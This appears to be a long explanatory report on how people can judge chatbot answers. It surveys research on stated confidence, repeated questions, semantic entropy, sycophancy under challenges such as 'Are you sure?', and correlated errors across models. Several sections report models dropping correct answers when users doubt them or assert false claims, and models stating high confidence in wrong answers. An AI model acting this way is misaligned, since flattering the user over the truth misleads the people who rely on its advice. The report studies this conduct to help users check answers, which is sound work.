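
Recent models differ greatly on both counts. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in every one of its 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were correct. A user who distrusted only answers with stated confidence below 90% would have caught none of its errors.

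Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. When it stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% of its answers were right. The same rule of distrusting answers below 90% would have flagged 8 of its 13 wrong answers (62%) and 18 of its 110 right ones (16%). When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents with irrelevant ones, the rule would have flagged 14 of 23 wrong answers and 23 of 95 right ones. That makes it a useful check, but the test had only 41 questions, and Sánchez's scoring program marked some right answers wrong because of their wording. Across all six models in the harder version, 72% of wrong answers came with at least 80% confidence, but this share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring.

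In medicine, models' stated confidence ranges from slightly too low to far too high. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 82% to 84% right and reported confidence slightly below that, while the older GPT-4o was overconfident. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), four freely downloadable models took Spain's exam for trainee specialists. Their average confidence was between 91% and 99%, and their accuracy between 62% and 76%. Extra medical training made one model less confident than the model it was based on, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

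ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models using the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and saying "25%" each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as one of the best. The questions were puzzles and obscure facts, so these scores may not carry over to advice. They do show that a user can't assume a newer model's confidence means more than an older one's.

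### How people read confidence

People respond to expressions of doubt, but chatbots' ordinary explanations convey little of the doubt that their makers could measure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compared people's confidence in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the probability the models themselves assigned to those answers, which chatbot users don't normally see. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned the right one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

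The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers analyzed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose their own answers, their choices were no more accurate. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

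A confidence percentage can mislead people who misunderstand what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users in March 2025. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

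In June 2025 the same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some screenshots had no extra information, while others had source icons, a confidence label, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), or sources with wording that expressed confidence or doubt. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

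People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw some indication of confidence, ratings averaged 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. Each difference was only 0.15 points, so people's ratings varied as much with the indicated confidence, which carried no information, as with whether the answer was right. Even answers shown with low confidence scored above the middle of the scale.

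The wrong medical answer started labetalol at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and allowed up to 7,400 mg a day instead of 2,400 mg. A lay reader could not have told from the rest of the text that these figures were too high. Participants were somewhat more sceptical of medical answers, rating them 3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. But the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic, so there is no sign that this caution helped them spot the wrong dose. Warren and colleagues remark that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly by topic.

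The wrong physics answer stated that acceleration is mass times force, when it is force divided by mass. It then multiplied 2 by 4 and got 8. A reader who redid the multiplication would have found it correct and might have trusted the answer more.

These small effects may partly reflect the setting, since participants looked at a screenshot and had no decision to make. Their trust changed sharply once the researchers told them whether the answer was right. It fell by an average of 1.4 points on the five-point scale after wrong answers and rose by about half a point after right ones. The drop was larger when the chatbot had sounded confident. People taking real advice may never learn that an answer was wrong.

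## What does it show when the AI repeats or changes its answer?

A user can check whether a chatbot gives the same answer again instead of asking how sure it is. Three common ways are to ask the same question in a fresh chat, reword it without changing the facts, or challenge the answer with "Are you sure?" The response to a challenge is harder to interpret because the chatbot is responding to the user's doubt rather than answering the question again.

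The chat has to be fresh because a model tends to stick to an answer already in the conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this in nine models on moral questions. They started each conversation with a verdict the model had reached in only a minority of its attempts, then asked it to answer again. The models switched to their usual verdict about half as often as they would have given it in a new chat, and about 40% as often when the conversation also contained reasons for the first verdict. Asking again in the same chat can therefore make an answer look consistent when the model might answer differently in a new one.

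### Invented details vary, but learned mistakes repeat

A language model writes by choosing one word or piece of a word at a time, partly at random, from those it rates as probable. If its training gave it a firm answer, it will give that answer nearly every time. If not, several answers may be about equally probable, and it will write any of them with the same fluency. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the resulting claims confabulations when they are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A lay reader could not fault either answer alone but could tell from seeing both that something was wrong, as with a contradiction inside one explanation.

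Asking again can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues mention that such mistakes can come from common misconceptions in the training data or systematic errors of reasoning. If most of the web pages a model learned from gave an old version of a law, the model would probably state the old rule in every new chat. An answer that is wrong because the user left out an important fact will also tend to be repeated, since the fact is still missing when the user asks the same question again.

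### Semantic entropy, and what a person can do by hand

Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning, so a program that only compares the text would find differences everywhere. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how much the meaning varies, which they call semantic entropy. It takes three steps:

1. The program asks the model the same question several times. The researchers used ten answers in most of their tests.
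2. Another language model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
3. The program works out what share of the answers falls in each group, and calculates how spread out they are.

If the shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the last step is:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

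The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning. This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the model's internal probabilities and worked about equally well.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, covering subjects such as trivia and life sciences. When they compared a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong answer had higher entropy 79% of the time. They used versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are much weaker than current models, and confabulations may make up a different share of current models' mistakes. The sorting step also caused some false alarms. For example, when a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the program counted these as different meanings.

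Long answers need another step, because a second attempt may mention different things. When GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, one version of a sentence might describe a person's family and another their profession. The researchers split the biographies into 150 separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

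A person can do much the same by hand. The tenant with the unprotected deposit could open three new chats and ask in each what a landlord in England owes for failing to protect a deposit. The question should leave out "one to three times the deposit", which would suggest the answer. The tenant then has to compare the meaning of the answers, not their wording. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the text of medical answers varied substantially between attempts even when the researchers set the models to be much less random than usual.

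Asking three times is a much coarser check than asking ten times. Suppose a chatbot gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time. A user who has received it once and asks twice more will get it both times in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and notice nothing. If the chatbot gives the wrong answer only half the time, the figure is 25%. The check only works if right answers are more stable than wrong ones, because a right answer that comes up 80% of the time will also change at least once in 36% of cases, causing a false alarm.

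### How often is a repeated answer wrong?

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested this using 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course put difficult questions to the models, asking each question 50 times. Some questions were graduate-level science questions with four options, and others were competition maths problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

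The table gives the results for science. An answer counts as wrong if the model's most common answer to the question was wrong. The last two columns, calculated from Ding's figures, show how well the check would work for a user who distrusted every answer with less than 80% agreement.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when at least 80% of attempts agreed | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
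| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 39% | 52% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 28% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 29% | 17% |

Users could learn almost nothing from whether GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, passed the test. It reached 80% agreement on 77% of the questions, more often than the smaller models, but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may lead a model to settle on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. GPT-4.1 was also consistently wrong for everyone who asked on 28% of the science questions, so many of its errors were not due to one person's wording.

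The check worked better when GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step. The chance of error then fell from 42% to 28% when agreement was high.

Ding also asked newer Claude models 48 of the science questions, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on about 37% of them overall and 20% of those with high agreement, so the check was useful. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 42% and 36%, so a repeated answer from a model like this is little reassurance. The published rates imply that Opus changed its answer on only six questions and was wrong on five of them, so a changed answer from such a model is a serious warning.

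These questions were much harder than most requests for advice, and a few may have had the wrong answer marked as correct. On a question that a chatbot nearly always gets right, a repeated answer will nearly always be right too, but most of the user's confidence should come from the chatbot's general accuracy rather than the repetition.

The form of the question also matters. Agreement was a better guide to correctness in maths than in science, probably because wrong answers are less likely to match when there are a thousand possible numbers than when there are only four options. A chatbot guessing at random would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a sixteenth of the time on a question with four options. A repeated answer is therefore more informative when the question asks for a dose, a deadline or the name of a law than when it asks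 whether a statement is true.

Ding also compared repetition with asking for a confidence percentage, using GPT-4.1 mini and 50 science questions. Repetition had a slightly stronger link with correctness, but 50 questions were too few to show that it was the better check.

### Rewording the question

Asking an identical question many times doesn't test whether the answer depends on the wording. Ding tested one such effect by reordering the four options in 48 science questions. GPT-4.1 chose the same content across three orders only 56% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini 35%. Both tended to avoid option D, whatever its content. An answer could therefore stay the same when the question is repeated but change when the options are reordered. Advice questions don't usually have lettered options, but users could try a similar check by changing something that should make no difference, such as the order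 in which they list their symptoms.

The wording of a legal question can greatly affect an AI's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found language models unreliable at judging the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts. It also describes earlier work in which researchers subtly changed questions about ordinary meaning to get the opposite judgement.

An AI may change its answer to a legal question even when the wording stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the facts and arguments from 500 real disputes and repeatedly asked which side should win. All three sometimes named different winners for the same dispute, even at the setting that makes their output as predictable as possible. These were hard cases in which both sides had an argument, so the variation may partly reflect uncertainty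 in the law. Asking more than once can still help a tenant deciding whether to sue, because a single answer may not show how close the case is.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related questions, a broader test than rewording one question. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model was prone to known mistakes about it. Among models with similar exam scores, the more consistent ones were more prone to those mistakes.

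A reworded question should also hide which answer the user wants. The tenant could write about "a tenant" and "a landlord" instead of "me" and "my landlord", so that the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. If the answer changes, the first one may have been biased towards the user.

### "Are you sure?"

If a chatbot changes its answer when challenged, that is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. The change may instead reflect sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, trace this tendency to training in which people rate a model's replies. They cite research showing that raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a right one, which can teach a model to treat any doubt as a reason to change its answer.

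Saadat and Nemzer asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The models had no search tool, so they had no new evidence after either message.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected |
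| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Asking Gemini 3 Pro "Are you sure?" did slightly more good than harm. With GPT-5.2, a user who asked the same question and accepted the second answer each time would have gone from 133 right answers to 67. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fairly steady when asked whether it was sure but lost 93 right answers when told it was wrong. GPT-5.2 did better when told it was wrong than when asked whether it was sure. A user can't guess which wording is safe for a particular model, and a new version may behave differently.

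The text a chatbot writes after a challenge is more informative than whether it changes its answer. In another part of their study, Huang and Zhang gave six models a long calculation to follow and then pushed back. Without pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new working in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges and contrary opinions, it did so in 70% to 91%, and between 85% and 94% of the replies with new working ended with the right answer. After a mild challenge, its wrong answers were 65 percentage points more likely to change than its right ones. By contrast, when a fairly confident user stated the opposite answer, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, and 98% of its replies without new working switched to the user's answer.

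Challenging an answer can reveal a calculation error if the chatbot redoes the calculation. With a legal rule or a fact about a drug, there may be nothing to recalculate, and if the chatbot apologizes and gives a different answer, the user has no reason to prefer the second one. If the chatbot searches the web after the challenge and cites a page, the user at least has a new source to check.

### Neutral requests and suggested answers

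Many people who ask an AI "Are you sure?" also say what they believe the answer is, or what a friend told them. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effects of doubt and suggestion by sending different messages after the same answers. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is free to download, which had answered 119 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
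| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the answer again, to be changed only if the model is sure it was wrong | 5 | 0 |
| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Says the answer seems wrong, but offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

Neutral requests did little harm, but they corrected almost nothing. The bare challenge corrected a few more answers and destroyed many right ones. Stating an answer moved the model towards it whether or not it was true, so the user got back what they had put in. (The ten losses in the last row are probably scoring errors, which Tran found behind most of the losses after a similar message.)

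Starting a fresh chat also corrected none of the 81 wrong answers. That result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because Tran set the model to choose the most probable word every time, which removes nearly all the variation that a fresh chat is meant to reveal.

Relevant information did get models to correct persistent errors. In 441 cases where one of four models had kept to a wrong answer, Tran showed the model a sentence from a reference document. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and 20 of 330 when it didn't. A sentence without the answer could also make a model abandon up to 70% of its right answers.

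Larger and newer models also respond differently to a user who expresses doubt than to one who suggests another answer. Huang and Zhang compared the two in eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using moral judgements that have no agreed right answer. After subtracting the changes that happened without pushback, they found that a contrary opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge without an opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an opinion added 3 points and a mild challenge added 15. Across ten of the models, how readily a model gave way to opinions did not predict how readily it gave way to bare challenges. Neither had much effect on Opus 5. Both kinds of pressure had much more effect on verdicts that the model had already reached inconsistently, so a challenge partly detects the same instability as asking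 again in a fresh chat, but it also adds pressure.

Researchers have not always separated the two. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) re-examines a sycophancy test whose challenge told the model it was wrong and demanded a concise reply, with three exclamation marks. The paper compares challenges that name an answer with ones that don't, and also tests versions without the exclamation marks. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in medical diagnosis. One simulated patient asks practical questions and then asks the model to reconfirm the diagnosis, while another repeatedly expresses vague doubt.

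The largest medical study tested only suggestions. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five freely downloadable models. In half of the trials, a model that had answered correctly then faced a user who asserted something false. When the user claimed to be a layperson, the models moved to the false claim at these rates:

| Model | Gave way to a layperson's false claim |
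| --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% |

These rates are much lower than the worst ones in maths, which is reassuring, although some of the models had the verified answer in their instructions. The overall rate was 6.3% with that answer and 7.8% without it. Users who claimed to be physicians swayed the models more often than laypeople did (9.0% against 5.1%). The rate depended even more on the question than on the model, so a low average doesn't mean that a model won't be swayed on a particular medical topic.

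A good argument for a wrong answer is more likely to change a model's right answer than a bare assertion is. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then showed them a plausible case for a wrong option. The models gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may differ when those modes are on.

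Models were more likely to abandon a right answer when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. GPT-5.1 then abandoned 30.4% of its right answers. So if a user gets different answers to the same question in two chats and pastes one into the other chat to settle the matter, the chatbot may accept whichever answer they paste in.

### What people do with conflicting answers

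A user who repeats a question and gets conflicting answers still has to decide what to believe. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied this with 252 people in the US and UK. Each person said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers had edited text from GPT-3.5 to make the passages otherwise similar, and participants could not look anything up.

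Conflicting passages slightly lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability (by roughly 0.16 standard deviations) and slightly improved their comprehension (by roughly 0.13). The researchers measured comprehension with three questions about the content, including the original one. The improvement appeared only after they adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right. It was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

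The study also recorded how often people dropped their own answer for the AI's. When all the passages a person read gave the right answer, 36 of the 38 people who had started with the wrong one switched to it. When all the passages gave the wrong answer, 18 of the 19 who had started with the right one switched. So when the passages agreed, people were as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one.

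Disagreement made people more cautious, but it again led some to right answers and others to wrong ones. Among people who read three conflicting passages, 27 of 38 who had a wrong answer followed a right majority, and 11 of 16 who had a right answer followed a wrong majority. Some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already thought. Another was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". A majority of three is weak evidence, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer 50 times. Disagreement is more useful for finding which claim to look up elsewhere than for choosing between the answers.

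## Is a second AI a real second opinion?

Asking the same chatbot again can't reveal a mistake it makes every time, but another chatbot may not make that mistake. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for using a second model for this reason. When a model is confidently wrong, its own confidence doesn't reveal the error, whereas a second model may assign the answer a low probability. Chatbot users don't see these probabilities, so they can only check whether the two chatbots give the same answer.

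### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots a yes-or-no question about a deposit, and each is right on 90% of such questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (81 ÷ 82).

Now suppose the second chatbot is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is. Each is still right 90% of the time, but both are wrong on 6% of questions (0.1 × 0.6). Each is wrong alone on another 4%, so they disagree on 8% and are both right on the remaining 86%. Of the answers they agree on, 86 ÷ 92 = 93.5% are right, only slightly better than the 90% the tenant got from one chatbot.

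| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81% | 86% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98.8% | 93.5% |
| Chance that the first answer is right if they disagree | 50% | 50% |

Goldman's ratio explains the drop. If the two chatbots' errors are independent, the second agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by nine. If they share errors, the second agrees 95.6% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

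The last row of the table doesn't change because when two chatbots disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and if they are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the right one. Shared errors make disagreements rarer but no less informative. As a check on the first chatbot, the second has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% if errors are independent, and a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 4.4% if they are shared.

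### How often do different models make the same mistake?

The second column is close to the results in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested three recent models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to choose the better of two replies to a user, and was correct in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models always fail on the same questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, the same as in the worked example.

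Switching to another company's model seems to help little. On the same pairs, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation barely changed after adjusting for question difficulty, measured by weaker models' failures, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the models make errors on the same questions.

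An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. (The 60% in the worked example is how often the second model gives any wrong answer when the first is wrong.) More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers. One model from Google and one from Writer, companies with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

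Agreement is still somewhat more informative on a question with four options than on a yes-or-no question, because two wrong chatbots may choose different wrong options. Suppose the two chatbots in the example choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong. An answer they agree on is then right about 96% of the time, but in nearly a quarter of their disagreements, neither is right.

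Users also can't screen out shared errors by asking each chatbot several times. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 of the science questions. On the 14 that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times, about twice as often as their general preferences for particular options would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Both companies' models tended to repeat these shared wrong answers when asked again.

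Financial questions often call for a forecast, and forecasts from different models also resemble one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate how likely events were. Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison may overstate the difference, because an unpredictable outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

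### Would more models, or a weaker one, help?

A panel of AIs adds less information with each new member. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a panel into an equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k models have an average error correlation of r, they count as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

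All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If their errors had been independent, 99.99% would have been right. Human annotators were much more independent, at 5.8 votes on the same measure. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings.

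A weaker model might make a more independent adviser. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones. But the small models were also wrong about 34% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT, Claude and Grok. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that combines the two:

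share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors. The first term is what independence would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. Putting in the figures from Hossain and colleagues gives these results for a user who checks a leading model's answer to a two-option question:

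| Second adviser | Catch rate | False alarm rate | First answer still right if they disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another leading model | 40% | 3.5% | 50% |
| A small model | 55% | 33% | 87% |

The small model catches more errors, but it also disputes a third of the right answers, so its objections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families also helped little. They tested 15 freely downloadable models by reading internal signals that reflect whether a model treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the researchers read the signals in another way.

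### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tests this on legal questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote 1,042 questions covering ten areas of law, and legal experts reviewed them. Fifteen models answered without web access, so the results reflect what they had retained from training and may understate what a chatbot with a search tool can do.

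On 305 of the questions, the models chose one of four options:

| | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models but lost to each of the best four, so polling would help someone who didn't know which model was good. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority of 15 models with this average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. But when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With only three wrong options, chance would produce some of this overlap, but many questions seem to have had one wrong answer that most of the failing models chose.

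Models of similar ability also gave similar answers, even when different companies made them. Claude Opus 4.5 shared more answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user who compares the best chatbots from two companies may therefore be comparing two of the most similar chatbots available.

At least one model in the panel was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% therefore isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that the collective "knows" the answer, although no vote can recover it. A right answer somewhere among fifteen is also no use to a person who can't recognise it. On 22 of the questions, only one, two or three models had the right answer, and to the user those models would have looked like the ones making the mistake.

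Software hasn't managed to pick the right model either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested four programs that choose which of 15 models to trust on each question. The best single model was right on 92.3% of a mixed set of questions, and for 96.7% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. None of the programs reliably beat the best single model. One of them, GPT-5-mini, received a description of every model's strengths along with each question and picked the same model every time.

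Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of 330 competition maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. That is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. When Chen removed the four answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model got wrong was 12.7%. People asking for advice rarely supply answer options, so their questions are more like these.

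The Colombian models also had more trouble when they had to write the answer. On 737 questions without options, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. The score measures how closely an answer matches an expert's, so it doesn't mean 55% of the answers were wrong. A legal team that marked a sample judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. Some of the worst results were on exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 statute lists a conciliator's duties.

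The models also got exact facts wrong in their citations. In a subset of 350 questions, they cited 5,140 numbered laws, articles and rulings. Of these, 53.2% supported the answer, 45.2% were real but the wrong source for the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, a model from Nvidia. GPT-5.4 itself sorted the citations, and the legal team's own check agreed with it in 91% of cases on whether a citation was wrong or invented. So if two chatbots state the same rule but cite different articles for it, at least one of the citations is worth checking.

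### What people do with several AI opinions

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people make better decisions with more AI advisers. Their 348 participants in Japan each judged 50 cases of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, and gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, not chatbots. Each was right on 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. None of the tasks involved professional advice.

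People did slightly better with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, they were right about 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, the typical (median) participant scored 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference in the reoffending task, and people were not significantly more accurate with five advisers than with one in any of the tasks.

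People used the advice differently depending on whether the advisers agreed. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the one most of the three advisers gave.

| Task | Switched to a right majority, 3–0 | Switched to a right majority, 2–1 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, 3–0 | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, 2–1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
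| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel led more people to correct their mistakes, but it also led more people to abandon right answers. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only a fifth of the time when all three advisers were wrong. One dissenting adviser made participants much more independent. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible here, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. People's confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a 2–1 split.

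When five advisers split 3–2, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much information, and some participants said that disagreement confused them. A majority of one may also have been too weak a signal to help. In another test, the researchers gave three advisers names, faces and a conversational tone, but this did not change how accurate people were or how much they relied on the advice.

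In the income study, the panel either agreed or disagreed with the participant. A chatbot user with a hunch may instead find one AI that agrees and one that doesn't. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer.

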